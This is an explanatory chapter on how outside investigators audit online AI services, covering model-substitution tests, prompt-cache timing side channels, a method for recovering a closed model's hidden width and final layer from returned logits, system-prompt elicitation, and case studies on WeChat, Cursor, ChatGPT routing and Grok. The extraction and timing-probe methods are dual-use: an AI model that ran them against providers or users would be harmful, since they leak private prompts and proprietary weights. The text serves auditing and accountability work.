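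## Identifying the model behind an online service

An investigator without a copy of the model can still study the wording of its answers, how long they take, any numbers that come with them, and any labels that programmers forgot to remove. This evidence mostly concerns the fourth of the six questions, what the server does with the data, which includes choosing a model to process each request. It also matters for the fifth, because the investigator can't attribute a behaviour to a model without knowing which model produced the replies.

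### Comparing samples of text

Several companies may host the same open-weight model at different prices. A host can save money by quantising the model, which means storing its weights less precisely. It can also train the model further, or watermark its output by nudging its word choices so that software can later recognise the text. All three change how often the model gives each possible answer. One answer reveals little, because language models normally choose words partly at random, so Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare many answers in *Model Equality Testing*.

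Let P be the distribution of answers from the published weights, which the researchers run themselves, and let Q be the distribution from the host's endpoint, the address at which it serves that model. The null hypothesis is P = Q. The researchers send the same prompts to both, several times each, and measure how similar two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character:

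k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}.

They then estimate a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If p and p′ are two answers from the reference model and q and q′ are two from the endpoint,

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where E means the average. Suppose that two reference answers agree at 30% of positions on average, two endpoint answers at 40%, and one of each at 25%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.50 = 0.20. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be nearly equal and the distance would be close to zero.

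Chance alone can produce a small distance. To find out how large, the researchers repeatedly draw two samples from the reference model and calculate the distance between them. If fewer than 1% of these distances are at least as large as the one they measured for the endpoint, they reject the hypothesis that P = Q.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% in simulations with quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker at distinguishing a model stored with 16 bits per weight from the 32-bit original. The test compares each character position separately, so it would also miss a difference between two models that use the same characters equally often at every position but combine them differently.

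In summer 2024, Gao and her co-authors tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the model. They flagged 11: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A flag means the answers differ, and the cause could be anything from a substituted model to a sampling setting. When the researchers asked for the continuation of a text about a book of interviews, three of Perplexity's answers named St. Martin's Press and the year 1988, while the reference model's answers varied. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sampling less randomly would also make answers repetitive, so this doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the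 model. *AgentProv* (2026), which audits services through how their models use tools, describes the 11 endpoints as having "silently drifted", but the test compared them with Meta's weights, not with their own earlier behaviour.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Together AI told customers that it quantised models, yet all its endpoints in the study passed, so either they were not quantised or the effect was too small to detect. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that they did not share the results with the company before publication.

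### Resold and substituted models

The weights of closed models such as GPT-5 are not public, so an auditor has to use the developer's official API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for "shadow APIs". These services resell access to closed models, often in countries where the developer does not sell it, and do not document where requests go. The paper identifies 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. If a reseller substituted another model, papers that used its service could report results for the wrong model.

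Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, eight models from each of three resellers. They used LLMmap, a program that sends a model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. For 11 endpoints, the closest match was not the model on sale. The GPT-5 sold by two of the resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. *AgentProv* treats such results as documented swaps. Zhang and colleagues are more careful, writing that a match supports an identification but does not prove it, and they do not claim to know the sellers' intentions.

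Some of the 11 failures may be identification errors or ordinary upgrades. In four of them, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and a reseller has no obvious financial reason to make that switch. The researchers also tested both methods on six endpoints of their own, where they knew which model was running. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. Those rates come from only three kinds of substitution, and a reseller might use others.

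A correct match doesn't guarantee good performance either. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. The researchers could not establish why.

Substitution is harder to detect when a host does it only some of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers hosts that substitute another model on random requests, and hosts that recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to avoid queries that a host could recognise. They rank the endpoint's answer to each prompt among answers from a genuine copy of the model they run themselves. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is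 equally likely to take any rank.

Honest hosts choose their own sampling settings, add default system prompts and penalise repetition, often without documenting it. A test that accepts only one set-up will wrongly flag some of these hosts, but allowing for every reasonable set-up may cause it to miss real substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026) adapted the tests of Gao and Zhu to allow for this variety and reports that, with 200 requests, neither had any power to detect a host that replaced 10% of answers.

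Their own method measures how surprising each answer is to the claimed model. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Let sₜ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to the token at position t, Hₜ the value of sₜ that the model would produce on average, and σₜ² its variance. The score of an answer is

z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜσₜ²).

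An honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all answers together, so the method looks for the temperature, which controls randomness, at which the scores best balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than an honest provider's settings would explain.

The highest false-alarm rate on any of 26 honest endpoints was 6.9%. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a host that replaced 10% of answers. When the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, served by Qwen's developer with default settings, the chance of detection was zero, and only 7% when a quarter of the answers were replaced. The same older model served by another company was detectable 69% of the time, so the outcome can depend as much on a host's settings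 as on the model.

This method requires the claimed model's weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) needs only query access to the official service and the reseller, so it works for closed models. *KBF* (2026) compares the two using factual questions at the edge of what a model knows, and interprets a failed test as inconsistency with the official service under the test conditions. Both approaches use the official service as the reference, so they don't help an investigator who distrusts that service.

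An auditor can test whether the model behind a service has changed between two dates. In the notation of *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), the null hypothesis is θ₀ = θ₁, where θ₀ and θ₁ are the model's weights at those dates. Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token at a time and tracks the average of these log probabilities. The method could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, which makes it cheap enough for continuous monitoring. A detected change means that the auditor needs to repeat her tests, but it doesn't show what the developer changed.

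### What response times reveal

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can write the first word of a reply. For each token, it calculates numbers called keys and values, which it uses again when it processes later tokens. In nearly all chat models, these numbers depend only on the token and the tokens before it, so if a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the server can reuse the stored numbers for that part and start replying sooner. This reuse, called prompt caching, saves money, but if all customers share one cache, a customer who gets a fast reply may be able to tell that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

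Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, turned this into a test. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which no other customer would have sent by coincidence. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the researchers recorded the time until the first token arrived. For comparison, they timed entirely new random prompts. They collected 250 times of each kind and calculated

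D = maxₜ [F_cached(t) − F_new(t)],

where F(t) is the share of replies that arrived within time t. A large D means that the prompts with a familiar beginning got faster replies. The researchers set a strict threshold, so that in a single test, chance would produce a false finding at most once in 100 million attempts.

The researchers tested for caching first within a single account, then between two accounts in the same organisation, and finally between two unconnected accounts. In September and October 2024, they detected caching at eight of 17 providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers on at least one model. OpenAI was one of the seven because of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation. These two results matched the companies' documentation,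 which is good evidence that the test measured what it was meant to.

This is a rare case in which an outsider obtained direct evidence on the fourth question. The timings showed that a server had kept something derived from one customer's prompt and used it when answering another customer. They did not show how long the company stored the prompt's text or whether employees read it.

The privacy risk was limited. An attacker could check a guess about the beginning of someone's prompt, but the researchers failed to reconstruct unknown prompts because a single wrong token prevents a match. Guessing would be easier where many customers use a known template and fill in personal details. The researchers notified the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the study came out.

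The timings from the same test indicated that OpenAI's embedding model is "decoder-only", a detail OpenAI had never published. A server can reuse its work on the start of a prompt with a new ending only if the numbers it computed for the earlier tokens do not depend on the later ones. This is true of decoder-only models but not of models that read the text in both directions.

A negative result is much less informative. DeepSeek openly used caching and reported the number of cached tokens with each reply, yet Gu and colleagues found no difference in its response times. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared text, model size, server load and hardware. An auditor who finds no timing difference in one test on a busy server should therefore not conclude that the provider has no shared cache.

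A provider may keep a separate cache for each account, but a reseller that sends all its customers' requests through one account makes them look like a single customer. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, asks whether OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, does this. *KeyPooling* (2026) studies resellers using the cached-token counts that providers report, so network delays don't affect the main measurement.

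Some ways of protecting customers would also prevent auditors from learning about a system from its response times. *Mirage* (2026) proposes keeping the shared cache but disguising response times once a pattern of requests looks like probing. An auditor's requests would probably look like probing too, so she would measure nothing unusual even though the server still shared its cache. Gu and colleagues recommend giving each user a separate cache, which would remove the leak. In either case, the auditor would see no timing difference between accounts and would have to rely on the company's description of its system.

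### The width of a hidden layer

In 2024, researchers showed that the numbers some services returned with their answers were enough to calculate part of a closed model's structure. At its last step, a language model has a list of d numbers, the hidden state h. It multiplies this by a matrix of weights W to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

logits = W h.

The model then converts the logits into probabilities. The number d is the model's hidden width. Wider models usually have more weights, so d gives a rough idea of the model's size, which developers of closed models often keep secret.

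Imagine a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of two. Its matrix W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts produce these results:

| Hidden state (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| (0, 5) | (0, 5, 5, −5) |

An outsider sees only the right-hand column. Each output has four numbers, but the third output is three times the first minus the second: 3 × (1, 2, 3, 0) − (3, 1, 4, 5) = (0, 5, 5, −5). The third output is therefore not independent of the first two, and neither would any further output be, because every output is a combination of the same two columns of W. The number of independent outputs, called the rank, is two here, which equals the model's hidden width.

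Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, prove the general result. If Q is the matrix of outputs from n prompts and H the matrix of their hidden states, then Q = W H, and so

rank(Q) ≤ d.

The two are equal if W and H both have rank d, which is almost always true once n is larger than d. In practice, rounding errors make every output look slightly independent, so the researchers look for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this method gave 2,047.

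Commercial services did not return complete logits, but several then offered options that let the researchers work them out. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the method on five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and spent no more than about two dollars on each. OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of two GPT-3.5 models. For ada and babbage, they also recovered the matrix W, up to an unknown linear transformation. W is one layer of each model, and they saw no obvious way to recover the others.

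Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested defences such as removing the option to raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, or refusing to combine it with log probabilities in one request. By October 2025, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log probabilities, and only for a handful of models. The restrictions hinder competitors who want to copy a model, but they also take the same data away from auditors. The monitoring method of Chauvin and colleagues, for instance, works only on services that return log probabilities.

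Even where the method still works, width identifies a model only crudely. LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B come from different developers but both have a width of 4,096, so a matching width is weak evidence that a host is serving the model it claims. If the host claims a model with that width and the outputs indicate 2,048, it is probably serving something else. A provider can also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) investigates altering the logits so that their rank no longer reveals the width.

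### The Kimi label in Cursor's traffic

The best-known identification of 2026 required no statistical analysis. In March, the maker of the programming tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. VentureBeat reports that within hours, a developer known as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning, a way of training a model with rewards.

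A label in a request shows which model the software requested, but the server could have sent the request elsewhere, or the programmers could have kept an old name for a new model. In this case, Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the company should have disclosed it from the start. Moonshot also confirmed the connection in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor then published the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), and Rush names Kimi K2.5 as the base in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

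Fynn had concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". The label was evidence of a connection to Kimi, but nobody could have worked out from it how much training Cursor had added. According to Robinson, the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power that went into the final model. Rush says Cursor first trained the model further on code-heavy data, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning.

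Outsiders also suspected that Cursor had broken Kimi's licence. According to cozypet's personal blog post *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, publicly asked why Cursor was neither respecting the licence nor paying. Moonshot later said that Cursor used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. If the blog's account is accurate, even a senior employee of the model's developer could identify the model without knowing the terms on which Cursor used it.

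Du reportedly relied on Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, being identical to Kimi's. His conclusion was right, but this kind of evidence can mislead. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether matching token counts for the same prompts show that two services run models of the same family. The method worked perfectly on the examples used to develop it. On new examples, it could assess only half of the cases, and among those it recognised half of the related pairs. Matching counts are good evidence that two services split and package text in the same way, but unrelated models can also do this.

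The discovery depended partly on luck. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it again for Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports, in connection with the later Composer 2.5, that the company has since begun training new models from scratch. It may therefore not need Moonshot's models for much longer.

### ChatGPT's safety router

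One product can also use several models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would use a router, software that chooses a model for each request, to switch to deeper reasoning when needed. Fortune (2025) notes that the documentation for the release listed the variants. In September, users who had chosen another model, such as GPT-4o, complained that some of their messages were going to a different model than the one they had picked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that users could not turn this off and that it was not clear when the switches happened.

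An investigator writing as lex-au, in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, dates the router's discovery to 27 September 2025 and attributes it to technical data that named an undocumented model, "gpt-5-chat-safety". In a public response that Willison (2025) posted the next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, the system could switch individual messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for those topics.

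The statement confirmed the switching but did not mention the name "gpt-5-chat-safety", which The Decoder attributes to users. OpenAI had already described routing for people in "acute distress" in a blog post on 2 September. Users discovered that the system covered a wider range of conversations than that post suggested, and that ChatGPT did not tell them about a switch unless they asked.

The name "ChatGPT" therefore doesn't identify precisely enough what an auditor tested. If she compares its answers to 100 questions about tax with its answers to 100 questions about grief, she may be comparing two models. Routing continued after the complaints. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1 Auto would still send each query to the model best suited to it (quoted in Willison, 2025). A record of such a test should include the date, the setting the user chose and whatever the service reported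 about the model for each message.

### What a model reports about itself

Turley also wrote that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. That can work if the surrounding software gives the model the correct name. A language model cannot inspect the server it runs on, so it produces a likely answer from its training and the text it is given. Its training text may contain many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude.

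Models commonly misidentify their developer. Of 41 models in *Just Ask* (2026), 11 claimed at some point to come from a different developer, most often OpenAI, followed by DeepSeek and Anthropic. *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to provoke such mistakes, found that models that misidentified themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) treats naming the wrong developer as one of several kinds of identity confusion, along with pointing users to another company's documentation and claiming another model's abilities.

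If a model that a reseller sells as GPT-5 identifies itself as Claude, that does not prove fraud. An answer of "GPT-5" is equally weak evidence that the model is genuine, because an operator can use the system prompt to tell any model to call itself GPT-5.

The same weakness affects system prompts that a chatbot appears to reveal. The text may be the operator's real instructions, a loose paraphrase, or an invention in the style of the many system prompts available online. Getting the same wording in several separate conversations makes invention less likely, but a model can repeat text it memorised during training. Confirmation by the company is much stronger evidence, as it was for Cursor's base model.

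Token counts can provide a partial check. While preparing their audit, Gao and colleagues compared the number of prompt tokens each host reported with the number they expected. The standard Llama 3.1 template adds the current date to every prompt, but the hosts' counts fit the older Llama 3 template instead, so the hosts were probably leaving the date out. Similarly, if a chatbot recites 900 tokens of instructions but the service counts only 300 tokens beyond the user's message, part of the recited text was probably not in the prompt. This check fails if the operator leaves its own instructions out of the count.

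Some companies publish their chatbots' system prompts. An investigator can save each version with its date and compare them, which may show that the company added or removed an instruction shortly before users noticed a change. A published prompt can be incomplete, because the software may add details about the user, descriptions of tools or retrieved documents. A router may also send the message to a model with different instructions. Suppose the lender from the first section publishes a prompt that instructs its assistant never to consider an applicant's nationality. The prompt would be good evidence of the lender's instructions, but the assistant might not follow them, and a separate program might use nationality before the model receives the request.

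## Testing how an online service behaves

An outsider cannot read the programs on the lender's server, but she can change one thing in her requests and see whether the results change. If a hidden function affects anything she can observe, this comparison may reveal it. Such comparisons help answer the fourth of the six questions, what the server does with the data. When a model stays on a company's machines, they are also the main way to answer the fifth, how the model tends to behave.

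### Surveillance on WeChat

WeChat, a messaging app from the Chinese company Tencent, had 1.15 billion monthly users in late 2019. Its server censors accounts opened with a mainland Chinese phone number, dropping forbidden content sent to or from them without notifying anyone. People with foreign accounts could send each other the same content freely. According to Citizen Lab's *WeChat Surveillance Explained* (2020), someone asked the researchers whether people with foreign accounts were also safe from surveillance. They answered that they thought so, then began to wonder how anyone could measure it.

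Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) describes how researchers studied WeChat through a side channel, an indirect sign of a process they could not observe. Decompiling the app would not have revealed the censorship rules, which are on the server. Recording its traffic would only have shown files going to Tencent, which has to receive them to deliver them.

The researchers already knew how WeChat censors files sent to Chinese accounts. The server calculates each file's MD5 hash, the kind of fingerprint the Xinjiang border app used, and looks it up in an index of files it has classed as sensitive. If the hash is there, the server blocks the file immediately. If not, it normally delivers the file and then analyses it, searching the text for banned words and comparing pictures with a blacklist. If it finds either, it adds the hash to the index. A sensitive document therefore gets through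 only the first time it is sent.

The researchers could use this to test whether the server analysed documents sent between foreign accounts. They would send a new sensitive document between foreign accounts only, then send the same document to a Chinese account. If the server blocked it at once, the document's hash was already in the index, so the server must have analysed it when it passed between the foreign accounts.

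The researchers set up two group chats, one with three accounts registered to Canadian phone numbers and the other with two Canadian accounts and one Chinese account. Each test could add a file's hash to the index, so they needed a new file every time. For documents, they started with a Word file containing the names Falun Gong and Falun Dafa, which refer to a spiritual movement banned in China, and added 64 random characters to each copy. For pictures, they used a cartoon mourning the dissident Liu Xiaobo and added random data after the end of the image, which changed the hash but not the picture.

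The table shows how many files WeChat blocked in the chat with the Chinese account.

| File | After a transmission between foreign accounts | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive document | 3 of 3 | 0 of at least 100 |
| Sensitive image | 60 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Harmless image with a sensitive image's hash | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Three documents is a small sample, but none of the 100 or more documents in the comparison group was blocked when first sent. The researchers had sent those documents while working out how document censorship operated, some just before the experiment and some during it.

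The image results were harder to interpret because WeChat had begun blocking some new images immediately. If the earlier transmission had made no difference, about 54 or 55 images in each group of 60 should have disappeared. The researchers calculated a probability of 0.00078 that chance would produce a gap as large as theirs.

The researchers then found a way to avoid the statistics. A known weakness in MD5 lets someone alter two different images so that they have the same hash. The researchers made 20 such pairs, each with one sensitive image and one harmless one. They sent the sensitive images between the Canadian accounts and, a minute later, sent the harmless ones to the chat with the Chinese account. WeChat blocked all 20. When they sent 20 harmless images made the same way without first sending the sensitive ones, all arrived. The harmless images contained nothing to censor, so the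 server was almost certainly matching their hashes to those it had stored a minute earlier.

It is unlikely that WeChat had instead become suspicious of the researchers' accounts and was blocking everything they sent to China. Citizen Lab did not check this directly, which it could have done by sending a harmless image with an unrelated hash straight after the sensitive ones. But more than 50 new documents got through on 3–5 December 2019, after two rounds of tests. In another experiment, the researchers sent a sensitive document between foreign accounts, withdrew it with WeChat's "recall" function, and waited an hour before sending it to the Chinese account. WeChat blocked it in all ten attempts, so a temporary block on the accounts would have had to last an hour each time to explain the result.

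The recall experiment also showed that recalling a message left the hash in the index, even though WeChat advised users in the European Union to recall messages to remove personal information. Five of the ten attempts used an account with a Belgian number and a connection through Belgium, and the result was the same as in Canada.

The experiments showed that the server analysed foreign users' files for political content and used the results to censor Chinese accounts. They did not show when this began, or whether Tencent linked the hashes to individual users or shared anything with the Chinese government. They also could not test ordinary chat text, which WeChat censors using lists of keywords instead of file hashes.

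Tencent's reason is uncertain too. It may have wanted foreign users' files because Chinese users, whom it censors, send too few sensitive ones to keep the index current. Analysing every file may have been simpler than separating the two groups, or Tencent may have been checking foreign users' files for something else, such as terrorist material. Citizen Lab found no evidence that the government had ordered the practice.

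The researchers had learned very little by asking the company. One of them requested their own personal data under Canadian privacy law, and Tencent's Singapore office helped them use an export tool. The file contained account details, contacts and logins, but no hashes. The office did not answer a follow-up request or a separate letter with eight questions. After the study came out, Tencent stated that all content shared among international users was private, according to Inquirer Technology's *WeChat content outside China used for censorship* (2020). This does not explain how the server came to block 20 harmless pictures. The statement could be true even if a server analyses every file, provided "private" means that no employee or other user reads the content.

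### Seven chatbots and the rules for voting

Testing a chatbot requires someone to judge whether its answers are right, whereas a test of WeChat can simply check whether a file arrives. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Digital tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search for a nonprofit. Innovating for the Public Good reported the interim results on 26 October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The testers had collected 151,872 answers to questions about voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races. They took their prompts from popular Google autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact wording.

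In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated facts in one in three of these answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

Error rates like these can differ from what voters saw if the test used the chatbots' APIs instead of their websites. A person who opens a chatbot's website gets a model together with the company's system prompt, its filters and, often, web search. Through the API, a developer usually writes the system prompt and chooses which tools to switch on. Search matters a great deal for voting rules, because a model without it may give a deadline that has changed since its training ended. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) lists directing people to accurate voting information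 as one of the company's election safeguards. If software in the Claude app does this, a tester who uses the API will not see it. An API test could also understate the errors voters saw, for example if the website gives free users a weaker model than the one the tester chose.

Testers can measure the difference between the API and the website by putting the same questions to both on the same day and having graders mark the answers without knowing which version produced them. If a chatbot was wrong on 33 of 100 questions through the API and 31 of 100 on the website, the choice of interface would account for almost none of the errors. If it was wrong on only 12 on the website, a visitor to the site would not have seen most of the errors found through the API.

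In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and others tested five models through developer interfaces. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reported that models were prone to sending voters to polling places that did not exist. In Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, the testers acknowledged that these interfaces can give different answers from the chatbots' websites. The results were still useful to anyone building a product on one of these interfaces, as the lender in the first section may have done. The lender's customers would then get the model with whatever safeguards the lender adds instead of those in the model developer's own app.

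### Grok and Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025) describes in *Grok* how he paid $22.50 for an account and reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked the chatbot whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and requested a one-word answer. The service displayed its steps, including a search of the social network X for posts by Musk containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. It then answered "Israel".

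The displayed search, which listed the 10 web pages and 19 posts found, is good evidence of what the service did. The reasoning shown beside it, including the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context", is weaker evidence of why, because a model's written reasoning may not match what determined its answer. The search does not prove that Musk's posts changed the answer, and testing that would require an investigator to compare many answers given with and without them.

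Other questions helped narrow down when Grok 4 searched for Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches in response to questions about abortion and US immigration, but none when someone asked for the best type of mango.

To see whether xAI had told Grok to consult Musk, Willison asked the chatbot for its system prompt and its search tool's instructions. Neither mentioned Musk, and the prompt called for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that Grok looked to Musk when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. A system prompt recited by a chatbot is weak evidence, but xAI soon gave almost the same explanation. In a statement that Willison reproduced on 15 July, the company said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that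 it had no opinion as an AI and searched for what xAI or Musk might have said.

xAI could examine the model and its logs, so its account deserves weight, although the company also had an interest in presenting the behaviour as an accident. It added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and published the change. Outsiders could confirm the new wording. They could not tell from it whether something in the model's training had encouraged the searches.

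This finding required no decompiling and hardly any money, but it depended on xAI's decision to display the steps. xAI could have hidden them without changing the behaviour, and someone who saw only the answer "Israel" would have had no reason to suspect a search.

### What can distort the results

Chatbots may give different answers to different people. *AI and Elections*, a study by the States United Democracy Center, a nonpartisan election-law group, tested a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browser window, and Google's AI in a browser with a history of visiting pages that cast doubt on elections. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) examined how answers changed when users stated their demographic characteristics. An account with no history makes a test easier to repeat, but few real users have one. An investigator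 can start with new accounts and then give some of them a history to see whether the answers change.

A place named in the question can affect a service's answer, and so can a location the service infers from the user's network address. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models about elections. According to ISD, the research institute that published the study, the 2,400 prompts included some tailored to ten states, chosen partly because their election rules had recently changed. If a tester in New York asks about Arizona and the service also uses her network address, her answer may differ from the one a voter in Phoenix would get, so she should also connect through Arizona.

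Language models' answers also vary at random. When one user asked Grok Willison's question, it searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". If a chatbot gives a wrong voting deadline in 30% of conversations, a person who asks three times has a 34% chance of never getting a wrong answer. Tests for rarer behaviour need more repetitions.

Small changes in wording can matter just as much. When Willison replaced "Who do you support" with "Who should one support", Grok produced a long answer with a table of arguments, despite the request for one word. In the midterms test, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4% of citations when the questions repeated common attacks on a candidate. The language of the question also mattered. Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for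 the same questions in English.

Autocomplete suggestions are a sensible source of prompts because they reflect what many people type into a search engine, but people may write to a chatbot differently, with longer questions and details of their own situation. Anthropic estimated from 250,000 conversations that 0.51% of American conversations in its app concerned elections or voting. A researcher would need to know what people asked in those conversations to estimate from a test's error rate how many voters received bad information.

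The grader can be wrong as well. Let e be the true share of wrong answers, s the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and f the share of correct answers that the grader marks as wrong. The measured error rate is then

m = se + f(1 − e).

If 5% of answers are wrong, and the grader catches 90% of those but also marks 5% of the correct answers as wrong, the measured error rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0925, nearly twice the true rate. When errors are rare, false alarms distort the result more than missed errors do, so a second person should check the answers marked as wrong before anyone publishes a percentage.

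Even perfect graders would get different failure rates if they defined failure differently. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections had at least one factual error, while 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Neither figure is comparable with the 13.9% from the October sample, which covered different questions and services and counted only wrong or outdated facts about voting.

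Finally, the company may change the service during the test. xAI altered Grok's instructions within days of the first reports, so anyone who tried to reproduce Willison's result a week later was testing a service with different instructions. An average over the whole test can also hide a change and give a poor picture of what users were seeing by the end. In the midterms test, the chatbots cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites over the full period to late October, but in October alone they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. Researchers at MIT dealt with this by tracking answers continuously on a public dashboard, described in *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026).

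### Preserving the evidence

After a company changes its service, an outsider may have only her own records left to examine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators with black-box access to keep full transcripts, with the time of each message and any version label the service reports. Investigators should also ask the provider early for anything else they need, because the longer they wait, the more likely an update has replaced the model.

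The investigator should record the whole conversation, the account's settings, the language and whether search was on, since a chatbot's reply can depend on all of these. If the service displays sources or steps, she should save those too, along with copies of the cited pages, because a website may correct an error, such as a wrong deadline, the next day. She should also keep the runs that did not produce the behaviour, because without them nobody can work out how often it occurred.

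Willison's record of the Grok search is a good example. He published a video of it, the text of the displayed steps, the exact prompt and a link to the conversation on xAI's site, and he mentioned the run that had turned out differently. Because xAI hosts the linked conversation, it is harder to fake than a screenshot, but xAI could also remove it, so the video and the text are necessary too.

If an investigator hashes each of her files and gives the hashes to someone else the same day, she can later rebut an accusation that she edited the files. MD5 is a poor choice because of the weakness that Citizen Lab exploited, but newer functions such as SHA-256 have no known weakness of this kind. A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since that day, but not that the service produced the text, so it helps if another person can independently get the same result before the company changes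 the service.

Repeating a test is more complicated on a chatbot than on a copied model file. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that the result may depend on factors including the model version, random sampling, the documents the system retrieves, the state of its tools and the router. If a second run gives a different answer, the investigator cannot tell whether the service has changed or the difference is random. Running the test twenty times on the first day and twenty times a week later would let her compare how often each answer appears.

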